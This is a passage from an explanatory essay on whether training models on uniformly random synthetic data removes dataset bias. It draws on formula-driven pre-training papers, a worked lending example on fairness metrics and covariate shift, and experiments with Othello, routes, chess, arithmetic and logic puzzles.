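# Does training on uniformly random synthetic inputs remove the biases of real data?

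## What is the claim that random training data is free of bias?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and the model then handles new cases in the same way. The examples are usually real data, such as photographs from the internet, text that people wrote or records of past decisions, and their content depends on how people collected them. Faces in a dataset of celebrities have fewer wrinkles than those of the general public, for example, and a model trained on that dataset can reproduce the difference. This is dataset bias, a distortion in a model that comes from which examples people collected or how they labelled them.

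Some researchers have tried to do without collected examples. They write a program that draws inputs at random, often by uniform sampling, which makes every value in a stated range or set equally likely, and they train on whatever the program produces. Part of the appeal is practical, since such data cost little, never run out and raise no questions of copyright or privacy. Several of these researchers add that the data also avoid the biases of real datasets. In steps, the reasoning goes:

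1. A model takes its biases from its training data.
2. This model saw no real data, because a program drew all of its inputs at random.
3. So this model does not have the biases of real data.

The conclusion could mean only that the model cannot have copied a distortion from a dataset it never saw, which is hard to dispute. It could also mean that the model has no biases at all and would treat people fairly in use. This broader claim requires a stronger premise, that training data is the only source of bias. Published versions of the argument tend to be a sentence or two long, and it is often unclear which claim the writers intend.

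### Who has made the argument

In *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021), Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues set out to replace ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Computer-vision researchers use ImageNet for pre-training, a first round of training that gives a model general visual skill before they adapt it to a particular task. Part of the complaint against ImageNet was that non-experts had labelled it and that some labels were mistaken or raised privacy and ethical problems.

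The substitute consists of fractals, intricate patterns that a short formula can generate. To make a category, the program chooses how many geometric transformations the fractal will use, from 2 to 8 with equal probability. It then draws six parameters for each transformation uniformly between −1 and 1. If the resulting picture fills enough of the frame, the program keeps it, and the parameters define the category, so no person has to label anything. Kataoka and colleagues concluded that, if the method became accurate enough, it might replace ImageNet to "protect fairness", among other things. Their experiments measured classification accuracy on standard image benchmarks and did not test fairness.

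Later papers on the same method, formula-driven supervised learning, repeat the point with less hedging. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Formula-driven Supervised Learning* (2022) lists societal bias, along with privacy and copyright, among the problems that formula-generated images avoid. *Visual Atoms* (2023) uses the strongest wording, calling the method "entirely free" of the usual ethical issues of natural images, including societal bias. *FDSML* (2026) still lists the "implicit biases" of real-image collections among the problems avoided.

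Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with language models in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. They begin with the complaint that natural language "inherits undesirable human biases". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. Lee and colleagues use a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell, draw the starting grid uniformly at random, and use a small neural network with random weights as the update rule. They discard histories that a file-compression program can shrink too far, since those are too simple to teach much, and train a language model to predict the rest before it sees any text. Their long-term aim is to pre-train entirely on "clean synthetic data" and then add a small, curated body of text. They do not claim that their present models, which later train on ordinary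 web text, code or mathematics, are unbiased. They make the first step of the argument and hope to reach the third.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a well-known one-line version of the first step in 2020, when he wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He was commenting during a dispute over PULSE, a model that turns low-resolution photographs of faces into sharp ones. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) quoted the remark in *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models* and produced evidence for it. They built a system that could redraw the same face in the style of different datasets. When they redrew faces from FFHQ, a varied set of photographs from Flickr, in the style of the celebrity collection CelebA-HQ, the faces gained make-up, lost wrinkles and became less varied in age, hair and skin.

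Yet Esser and colleagues also insisted that datasets are not the only cause of societal bias in models, and LeCun's sentence is compatible with that. Biased data can be enough to produce a biased system even if other causes can produce one too, so unbiased data does not guarantee an unbiased system. LeCun was also not writing about random data, so his remark supports the argument less than it seems to.

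Researchers also had a new reason to write about bias. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its positive and negative consequences for society. The requirement had some force. According to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers, and the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition of changes. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and found that 72 of them, or 24 percent, discussed bias. Few of the writers defined dataset bias, and it was not always clear whether they meant discrimination or a technical error. Most submitted statements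 were about 100 words long, which is too short to defend a claimed benefit. Prunkl and colleagues worried that overstated benefits and missing risks would give readers a false sense of security.

*LRM-Zero* (Xie, Bi and colleagues, 2024) contains a later version of the random-data argument. The paper describes a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional objects from a few pictures. The training objects were assemblies of one to nine simple shapes, such as cubes, cones and spheres, which a program scaled, turned and placed at random. The section on broader impacts says that synthesized data would largely reduce the bias found in real datasets. This is more careful than "entirely free", and the caution is necessary because the program took the surface textures from an existing collection. The main evaluations measure the quality of the reconstructions and do not test the claim about bias.

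### Three kinds of artificial data

Step 2, that the model saw no real data, is false for much of what is called artificial data. It is true for formula-generated data, such as fractals and cellular automata. A program draws random numbers and a rule turns them into an image or a sequence, without using any photographs or sentences.

Rendered data come from a simulator, much like the software behind a computer game. *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool that fills a virtual scene with objects, simulates their motion and turns the result into near-photographic images. A script can pick the objects and their velocities at random, but the objects come from collections that people put together, so an object that nobody modelled or scanned will never appear. One collection holds 51,300 digital models in 55 categories, and another holds about 1,000 scans of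 household goods.

Some synthetic data comes from generators fitted to real data. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from an enormous number of photographs, then turns random numbers into new pictures that resemble those photographs. Although the numbers are random, what the pictures show depends on what the generator learned. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) uses Stable Diffusion to make an artificial version of ImageNet, and says that such copies "have no reason to be immune to bias".

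Data described as synthetic can still come from models trained on real data. In *A Dataless FaceSwap Detection Approach Using Synthetic Images*, Jain, Memon and Togelius (2022) trained a detector for pictures in which one person's face replaces another's, and presented their method as one that needs no real data. Their faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a generator trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. But StyleGAN3 had been trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of real people, and the two face-swapping programs had been trained on another collection of real faces.

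Jain and colleagues found smaller differences in accuracy between ethnic groups than in a detector trained only on real photographs. In one comparison, the largest difference fell from 22 percentage points to 7. But the detector with the smaller difference had also been trained on 12,000 real photographs. Across age groups, the difference rose from 34 points to 37, though some age brackets held very few pictures. The improvement for ethnicity may well be genuine, but it cannot be due to the absence of real data, because real data were present at every stage.

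In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) gave StyleGANv2, an earlier network of the same family, random weights and never trained it. The abstract patterns it produced count as formula-generated. If the network had been trained on photographs of faces, its output would belong in the same category as Stable Diffusion's.

People also make fairness claims about generators fitted to real data. *Instruction Mining From Images* (Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) used a trained model to write questions and answers about existing images. Its broader-impact statement describes synthetic data as a path to fairer models because inherent biases "can be balanced out", but adds that badly trained models could amplify those biases instead. Balancing differs from random drawing because someone has to know what the biases are before correcting for them. The claim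 that a model escapes real-world bias because it was never exposed to real data is plausible only for formula-generated data.

### Early warnings

Some early doubts about the argument came from researchers who were making artificial data themselves. Baradad and colleagues trained vision models on many kinds of random image, including "dead leaves", which are made by placing shapes at uniformly random positions until they cover the canvas. They had listed inherited human biases among the drawbacks of real datasets, but they were cautious about their own data. They wrote in their conclusion that it was "tempting to believe" this data would reduce dataset bias, but that bias might still exist. Such bias might have no social origin, yet could still affect some parts of the test data more than others. Their results include a small example of bias that didn't come from human prejudice. A network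 trained on dead leaves made only of upright squares learned to respond only to structure aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes.

Greff and colleagues state in their abstract that synthetic data "can circumvent or mitigate" problems of bias, but in their discussion of ethics they add that any explicitly constructed dataset is vulnerable to the biases of the process that constructed it. They still favour synthetic data, without claiming that it is free of bias, because people can discuss its biases earlier and control them more easily. They also warn that differences between the synthetic data and the real world would need explicit evaluation.

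### Inputs, labels and the meanings of "bias"

Each training example pairs an input, X, with a correct answer or label, Y. The input distribution, written P(X), is how often each possible input occurs. The labelling rule, written P(Y|X) and read as "the probability of Y given X", is whatever assigns the correct answer to each input: a formula, a person, a record or another model. Together they determine how often each pair turns up:

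P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Sampling inputs at random changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not how labels depend on them, P(Y|X). This is easy to miss with fractals, because the same formula generates both the image and its label, and neither involves people. When the label is a judgement about a person, it has to come from another source and may be biased.

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, each described by three features: income (high or low), postcode (favoured or not) and group (A or B). These features allow eight types of applicant. Group membership is a protected attribute, a trait for which unequal treatment is a legal or ethical concern. The label is whether the applicant would repay a loan. For simplicity, assume that everyone with a high income would repay and no one with a low income would.

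| | Favoured postcode | Other postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 45 | 5 |
| Group A, low income | 25 | 25 |
| Group B, high income | 15 | 35 |
| Group B, low income | 5 | 45 |

Incomes are the same in both groups, but 70 of the 100 applicants from group A live in favoured areas, compared with 20 of the 100 from group B. This makes postcode a proxy for group, meaning a feature that stands in for another.

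"Bias" can mean at least three things here. Statistical bias is an error in an estimate that does not average out over repeated samples. If the lender estimates its repayment rate from favoured postcodes alone, it gets 60 out of 90, or 67 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent. Social bias is unjustified disadvantage to a group, as when the lender turns away reliable applicants from group B more often than equally reliable ones from group A. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If the training examples contained only high earners from favoured postcodes and low earners from other ones, "approve high incomes" and "approve favoured postcodes" would both fit perfectly, and the learning method would determine which one the model learned. Dataset bias can lead to either of the first two. A model has inductive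 bias whatever the origin of its data, because that bias comes from the learning method.

Two measures put numbers on the differences between groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference in the share of favourable decisions. The equalised odds gap takes the correct answers into account. It compares the groups on the true positive rate (the share of good payers whom the lender approves) and on the false positive rate (the share of bad payers whom it approves anyway), and takes the larger of the two differences. With Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay:

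demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ=1 | A) − P(Ŷ=1 | B)|

equalised odds gap = the larger, for y = 1 and y = 0, of |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, B)|

Suppose the lender approves everyone from a favoured postcode. It accepts 70 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, a demographic parity gap of 50 points. It accepts 90 percent of good payers in group A and 30 percent in group B, and 50 percent and 10 percent of bad payers, so the equalised odds gap is 60 points. If the lender decides by income alone, both gaps are zero. One gap can also be zero when the other is not. If 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B had high incomes, a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would have an equalised odds gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 20 points.

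A lender that followed the random-data approach would replace its past applicants with artificial ones drawn uniformly from the eight types, so each type would make up 12.5 percent of the training data. In the table, high earners from group A in favoured postcodes make up 22.5 percent of applicants, and low earners from group B in favoured postcodes make up 2.5 percent, so the draw would change the mix considerably. The lender would still have to decide what to enter under "repaid", because artificial applicants have no repayment records.

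## What does uniform random sampling remove?

Suppose the lender fills in the missing answers itself, entering "repaid" for every artificial applicant with a high income and "did not repay" for the rest, and suppose these labels are correct. The argument for random data is strongest here, because only the choice of inputs is in question.

### What disappears from the data

In the table of 200 applicants, postcode and group go together. Their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither feature helps to predict the other, is 0.50. If a program draws each feature separately and uniformly, every combination is equally likely:

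P(income, postcode, group) = P(income) × P(postcode) × P(group) = ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

All the correlations in this distribution are zero. A batch of n applicants drawn from it will still contain some correlations by chance, typically of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 applicants and 0.01 for 10,000. By contrast, if the lender collected more real applicants from the same town, the correlation between postcode and group would stay near 0.50 however many it added.

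Uniform sampling also makes every combination of attributes about equally common. Among 8,000 applicants with the same mix as the table, about 200 would be low earners from group B in favoured postcodes. A uniform draw of 8,000 would include about 1,000 of them, give or take 30.

Uniform random sampling also removes the record of past decisions. A real lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records have no outcomes for anyone it turned away. If its staff used to reject reliable applicants from group B, the records contain too few of their outcomes to reveal the mistake. A program that generates applicants at random has no such history and no personal files that a model could memorise.

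All this applies only to values that somebody put on the list, and only if the program keeps every sample. The fractal programs described earlier discard images that leave too much of the frame empty, so the parameters of the remaining fractals are no longer strictly independent.

### How a shortcut loses its advantage

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not the rule the model should learn. "Approve favoured postcodes" is a shortcut for the lender. It is right for 130 of the 200 applicants in the table, or 65 percent. Now suppose the lender would otherwise train on its older records, which come from a time when rich and poor lived further apart and postcode agreed with income in 90 percent of cases.

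| | 1,000 old records | 1,000 uniform draws (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| High income, favoured postcode | 450 | 250 |
| High income, other postcode | 50 | 250 |
| Low income, favoured postcode | 50 | 250 |
| Low income, other postcode | 450 | 250 |
| Postcode rule is right | 900 (90%) | 500 (50%) |
| Income rule is right | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |

A model that uses only postcode is right 90 percent of the time on the records and 50 percent of the time on the uniform draws. Training reduces a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A postcode model that is always 90 percent confident has an average loss of 0.33 on the records and 1.20 on the uniform draws. A model that ignores its inputs and gives every applicant a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69, so training on uniform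 data pushes the model away from using postcode.

Training on the records also penalises the shortcut, but less, because only 100 of the 1,000 records distinguish the two rules, compared with about 500 of the uniform draws. A model trained on the records could easily rely partly on postcode if it had little data or if training stopped early. That would matter for fairness, because approving by postcode, unlike approving by income, treats the two groups very differently.

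### Four conditions for the benefit to reach real people

The lender wants good decisions about real applicants, and a model that does well on artificial ones will make them only under certain conditions.

1. The labelling rule is the right one. If loan officers had judged the artificial applicants and marked down group B, the model would have learned to do the same, and the uniform inputs would not have prevented it.
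2. The model can represent the rule. A model that receives only the postcode cannot approve by income, whatever data it trains on.
3. The samples cover the inputs that people will present. The eight types cover everyone in this example. But if income were a number and the program drew it between 20,000 and 80,000, nothing in training would settle what the model does with someone who earns 150,000.
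4. The lender wants the same rule in use. If it later offers mortgages, and existing debts matter for those, a model that has learned "approve if income is high" will apply the wrong rule very accurately.

Of these conditions, random sampling can help only with coverage, and only if the ranges are wide enough.

### Why the mix of inputs can stop mattering

When a lender trains a model on uniform draws and then uses it to assess real people, the input distribution, P(X), changes but the labelling rule, P(Y|X), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the standard analysis. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true rule exactly, ordinary training arrives at that rule in the limit of unlimited data, however unrealistic the mix of training inputs.

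Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof. Write q(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. The model's average loss exceeds that of the true rule by

extra loss = Σₓ P(x) × D(x), where D(x) = Σᵧ P(y|x) × log [P(y|x) / q(y|x)]

D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for input x are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two match. The input distribution only sets the weights on these terms. If the model can bring every D(x) to zero, the total is zero for any weights, so the true rule is the best solution for the old records, the uniform draws and the 200 applicants alike. But errors on an input with zero weight don't add to the total, however large they are, so coverage has to be a separate condition.

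When no setting of the parameters fits everywhere, the model has to be wrong somewhere, and the weight each input gets in training determines where. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) warns that the model that best fits the training inputs can then differ drastically from the best model for use. For large samples, Shimodaira's remedy is to weight each training example by how common its input is in use relative to training. A later section covers what this means for groups of people.

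Under this result, an unrealistic mix of inputs does no harm if data and training time are unlimited. That applies equally to a lender that trains on uniform draws and to one that trains on its old records, as long as the records are correctly labelled and include every type of applicant. The result therefore doesn't favour uniform draws over such records. Any advantage of uniform inputs has to come from data and training time being limited.

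Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the analysis to limited data. They proved that, for a large class of models that contain the true rule, the extra loss in use shrinks roughly in proportion to

Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

and that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. I_S and I_T are matrices that measure how much the training inputs and the inputs in use reveal about the model's parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The formula makes it possible to put a price on correlated features. Take a model that predicts a numerical score as a weighted sum of income and postcode, each coded as −1 or +1. If the lender trains on uniform draws, the trace is 2, whatever mix of applicants it meets later. If it trains on the old records, where income and postcode have a correlation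 of 0.8, and then meets applicants for whom they are unrelated, the trace is 5.6. It would need about 2.8 times as many examples to do equally well.

Ge and colleagues argue that this assumption is increasingly realistic because large modern models can express almost any rule. I think this is only partly reassuring, because their main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, which is not generally true of neural networks. They also cite work on kernel methods, a more flexible family of models, in which ordinary unweighted training is provably not the best choice under covariate shift. Experiments are needed to test whether a network trained on random data finds the right rule.

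### Random games against championship games

Board games suit such experiments because anyone can check a move against the rules. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained small language models only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. One model learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Li and colleagues then gave the models unfinished games that were not in the training data and checked whether each model's most probable next move was legal. The model trained on championship games chose an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the model trained on random games.

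A likely explanation is similar to the lender's problem. Strong players rarely make bad moves, so a model trained only on their games gets few examples of legal but bad moves and has little basis for distinguishing them from illegal ones.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later gave the same two models a harder test, sometimes replacing the model's move with another legal move, chosen at random. Both models produced legal games without these replacements. With one move in ten replaced, the championship model completed only 5 percent of games without an illegal move, while the random-game model completed 97 percent.

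But the random dataset was nearly 180 times larger. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on different amounts of each type of game, which allows a fairer comparison. With 20,000 training games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 26.8 percent of the time when trained on random games and 17.7 percent when trained on championship games. The other six models also did worse with random games. After 2 million random games, GPT-2's error rate was still 10.4 percent, compared with 5.6 percent after the full championship set. The error rates fell below 0.1 percent only with the full random dataset.

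These error rates show that much of the gap from 2022 came from the amount of data. They don't prove that championship data are better, because they were measured on held-out games of the same type as the training data, and championship games may be easier to predict. The advantage of random data here is quantity, since 20 million games can be generated.

### Random walks against shortest paths

In their main experiment in 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained models on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of turns such as "north, east, north". Some models learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths with simulated traffic delays, and some from random walks. Models in all three groups almost always predicted a legal next turn.

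When random legal turns replaced half of each model's choices, the model trained on shortest paths never completed a valid route, while the model trained on random walks did so 97 percent of the time. The comparison was again unequal, because the random-walk model was 17 times larger and had about 39 times as much text. However, the model trained on traffic-adjusted routes was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much text as the shortest-path model, yet it also failed every route in the same test. Size alone therefore does not explain the result, and variety in the routes probably mattered.

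Vafa and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the random-walk model was far from having learned the real street layout, because the map they reconstructed from the model's routes included impossible streets and flyovers that do not exist.

Later work has largely reversed that verdict. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a route. From these they could identify the current position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections, compared with 12.7 percent of intersections for the shortest-path model. The random-walk model did contain an accurate map, but it sometimes failed to track its position on that map.

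It lost track of its position most often deep into a ride that was still far from its destination. Training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, while test rides began a median of 32 moves away. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1 percent of cases under training conditions, but 5.4 percent in the test. Random sampling covered these states poorly because a random walk chooses one turn at a time and reaches some situations very rarely. The lender's program avoids this problem by drawing complete applicants from a list of eight types.

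### Did the inputs or the labels make the difference?

Another problem with using these experiments to support the random-data argument is that they change the labelling rule as well as the inputs. The lender changes only the inputs. In the games and routes, the input is the sequence of moves so far and the label is the next move. Switching from championship games to random games changes the positions the model sees, but it also changes the label from "what an expert would play" to "any legal move". The change in labels could account for much of the benefit.

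In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models in two ways that help to separate these effects. Some models learned to predict the next move in the game. Others learned to give every legal move equal probability, so their labels followed the same rule whether a position came from a random game or a human one. Balogh and Jelasity then played each model against programs that made only legal moves and recorded how often the model replied with an illegal one.

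Against an opponent that moved at random, a model trained the ordinary way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for a model trained on 16 million human games. When the labels were the legal options, the figures were 87 percent with random games and 91 percent with human games. The type of training game therefore made much less difference once the labels followed the same rule, although both models failed so often that the test could hardly have shown a large difference.

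The chess results also count against any general claim that random data teach the rules better. The model trained on human games failed more often from unfamiliar positions, with its failure rate rising from 11 to 50 percent after 60 random opening moves. But the model trained on random games failed even more often, at 67 percent, although it started from openings in its own training data.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) compares two ways of training a language model to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. One model was trained on the output of a planning program that looks for short solutions, and the other on random sequences of valid actions, with the same number of training examples for each. The randomly trained model ranked every valid next action above every invalid one in 80 percent of test problems, compared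 with 9 percent for the model trained on efficient plans. However, a simple classifier could tell valid from invalid actions almost perfectly using either model's internal activations, so the efficient plans had evidently taught the distinction too. The predictions of the model trained on those plans did not reflect it, probably because training rewarded only the next action in an efficient plan.

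The model trained on random actions also did worse on problems larger than those in its training. All the models had trained with three to five blocks. With six, the model trained on efficient plans reached the goal 59 percent of the time, and the model trained on random actions never did. The random sequences often returned to earlier arrangements and so explored few new ones. When Emami and colleagues prevented this, the success rate with six blocks rose to 53 percent, but the model became much worse at ranking valid actions above invalid ones.

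In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a related limit when they moved models from one task to another. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, then adapted them to small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the position of the discs. The networks tended to treat different positions as the same if they allowed the same legal moves. They had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, but not enough for the new tasks. A lender could have the same problem if it adapted its income model to decide, say, which borrowers need longer to repay, because the original training didn't require the model to learn about that.

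## Is uniform sampling neutral?

Uniform sampling looked simple in the lender's case because each feature had only two values. But income is really a number, and a program can draw a number uniformly on more than one scale. Suppose applicants earn between 20,000 and 80,000 a year and all want a loan of 80,000. If the program draws income uniformly, a third of the artificial applicants earn less than 40,000. If it draws the logarithm of income uniformly, half of them do, because incomes from 20,000 to 40,000 are then as likely as incomes from 40,000 to 80,000. If it draws the ratio of loan to income uniformly, from one to four, two thirds of them do. All three programs sample uniformly, but they would train the lender's model on quite different mixes of applicants.

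### Uniform in what?

If x is uniform between a and b, and y is another way of expressing the same quantity, the density of y (how thickly the draws fall around each value) is

p(y) = 1/(b − a) × |dx/dy|

where dx/dy is the rate at which x changes with y. So y is uniform too only if that rate is the same everywhere, as when the lender converts dollars to euros. Taking a logarithm or a ratio stretches one part of the range and squeezes another.

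People usually defend uniform sampling with the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle, now known as Bertrand's paradox, in which this principle leads to several answers. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

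- If both ends fall uniformly around the circle, the probability is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The other end then has to land on the third of the circle that lies opposite.
- If the chord's distance from the centre is uniform between zero and the radius, the probability is 1/2, because the long chords are those within half a radius of the centre.
- If the chord's midpoint is uniform over the disc, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall inside a circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area.

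Ignorance about the chord gives no reason to prefer any of these. The question has a single answer only once somebody specifies how to draw the chord, and that answer depends on the drawing procedure. A data generator is a drawing procedure in the same sense.

Lists have the same problem as scales. If the lender's program drew uniformly from a list of ten postcodes, two of them favoured, 20 percent of its applicants would live in favoured areas instead of 50 percent. Kataoka and colleagues' fractals are uniform in the parameters of a formula, but this does not make every kind of picture equally common. In the random walks through Manhattan, each possible next turn was equally likely, but some situations a driver could be in came up far more often than others.

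### Even inputs, uneven answers

A choice of scale for the inputs also determines how often each answer comes up. Arithmetic is a good place to see this, because the frequencies are known exactly. The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 12 and 18 it is 6. Two large random numbers are both multiples of k with probability 1/k². After division by k, they have no further factor in common with probability 6/π², about 0.61. Multiplying these gives

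P(greatest common divisor = k) = 6 / (π²k²)

The greatest common divisor is 1 for about 61 percent of uniformly drawn pairs of integers, 2 for 15 percent, and 100 for roughly one pair in 16,000.

*Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of pairs of integers drawn uniformly between 1 and a million. With numbers written in base 10, the model was right on 84.7 percent of new uniform pairs. But on a test set where each divisor from 1 to 100 was about equally common, it got only 13 of the 100 divisors right. These were the ones that could be identified from the last digits of the two numbers, such as 2, 5 and 20. For any other pair, the model gave the largest of these 13 that divided both numbers, so it answered 5 when the true answer was 15 and 1 when it was 7. With numbers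 written in base 997, the model got only the divisor 1 right out of those up to 100, yet it still scored 61.3 percent on uniform pairs.

With uniform draws, 90 percent of the numbers are above 100,000, and a pair such as 6 and 9 almost never appears. Charton also tried log-uniform draws, which are uniform in the logarithm and so produce as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones. This left the frequencies of the divisors unchanged but gave the model many small, easy examples. Another variant also made large divisors more common, with divisor k appearing in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/k².

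| Training pairs, base 10 | Divisors learned, of 100 | Accuracy on uniform pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 84.7% |
| Log-uniform numbers | 48 | 97.6% |
| Log-uniform numbers, more large divisors | 65 | 94.3% |

Uniform training pairs gave the worst result in both columns, even though the accuracy test also used uniform pairs. Without the small numbers, raising the share of large divisors increased the count only from 13 to 14.

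Charton also trained a model on uniform numbers with every greatest common divisor made equally common. Its accuracy on uniform pairs fell from 81 percent after one round of training to 6 percent after the next and 4 percent after the one after that. The model still sorted pairs into groups, such as all those whose divisor was 1, 3, 7, 9 or another number that the last digits do not reveal. In the unbalanced data, 1 was by far the most common answer in that group, so the model gave 1 for every pair in it. With balanced data, no answer was much more common than the others, and the model's answer for the whole group jumped from 1 to 19 to 73.

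An earlier experiment shows how sampling each input independently can fix a property of the whole. Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, trained models to calculate the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers that mirrors itself across the diagonal. Such a matrix stretches space by some factor along each of several perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues are those factors. The program drew every entry of a 5-by-5 matrix independently and uniformly between −10 and 10, which is the usual meaning of a "random matrix". The eigenvalues of such a matrix are far from uniform. As matrices grow, they approach a semicircle law,

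p(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²)

where λ is an eigenvalue and σ sets the width of the curve. Eigenvalues cluster symmetrically around zero and never go much beyond 2σ. A matrix with only positive eigenvalues is rare under this scheme, although statisticians use them all the time, because a table of how several quantities vary together is of that type.

The trained model was right for 100 percent of new matrices from the same program and for none of the matrices with only positive eigenvalues. On matrices whose eigenvalues followed three other common distributions, it scored between 19 and 60 percent. Adding matrices with only positive eigenvalues to the training data fixed that failure but lowered accuracy on most of the other types. A model trained on matrices built around eigenvalues drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, scored between 94 and 100 percent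 on every type of test matrix, including those with independent uniform entries.

Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, repeated the comparison with seven eigenvalue distributions. Models trained on the usual random matrices scored between 0 and 39 percent on the other six, and generalised worst among the models trained on distributions that spread around zero. Models trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues scored 100 percent on all seven. They also needed fewer examples to reach 99 percent accuracy on the usual matrices, 2.7 million compared with 3.6 million for models trained on the usual matrices themselves.

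Laplace matrices may not work because they include more extreme cases. Charton tested this explanation on matrix inversion, a different task where other properties make a matrix difficult. The training set with the mildest cases generalised about as well as sets with many more hard ones. So it is still unclear how to pick the best generator in advance.

### When rebalancing backfires

In *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), Charton and Narayanan tried a simple remedy that these results might suggest, making the rare cases more common, and mostly got worse results on another arithmetic task. The task comes from the Collatz sequence, where each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number, adds one and then halves the result. From an odd start, the sequence climbs for some steps and then falls until it reaches an odd number again, which the model has to predict. For example,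 the sequence climbs from 7 to 11, 17 and 26, then falls to 13, so the model is given 7 and has to predict 13.

Half of all odd numbers lead to a climb of one step, a quarter to two steps, an eighth to three, and so on. Models trained on uniform draws learned the short climbs and failed on the long ones, much as the divisor models learned the common divisors. Charton and Narayanan then made every climb from 1 to 16 steps equally common in training. Accuracy fell from between 25 and 89 percent to about 1 percent or less for models that read numbers in an odd base. Results for even bases ranged from slightly better to much worse. In base 50, accuracy fell from 89.5 to 49.3 percent. A milder rebalancing also ruined accuracy in odd bases and had mixed effects in even ones.

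The test set kept the natural proportions, which favours models trained on them. But this can't explain scores near zero, because a model that handled only the easiest quarter of the numbers would have scored 25 percent. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the models in odd bases may need the natural surplus of short climbs to learn at all. Certain uneven distributions seem to help with some tasks, but nobody has a general account of which ones do.

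### Two samplers for the same puzzles

A study of logic puzzles is harder to explain away than the arithmetic results, where a critic could say that the models had hardly seen the cases they failed on. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces SimpleLogic, a set of puzzles about a person named Alice. Each puzzle lists some facts, some rules and a statement, which is labeled True if it follows from the facts and rules and False otherwise. For example, if Alice is kind, and the rules are "if kind, then calm" and "if calm and tall, then brave", then "Alice is calm" is True and "Alice is brave" is False. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. The answer takes up to six steps of reasoning.

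Drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles is useless because over 99.99 percent of the draws have exactly 30 adjectives and 120 rules, the largest numbers allowed. With 30 adjectives, there are 122,670 permitted rules, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible puzzles by about that much (if the same rules in a different order count as a different puzzle). Puzzles with 120 rules therefore far outnumber all the others, and a training set drawn uniformly would contain almost no short ones.

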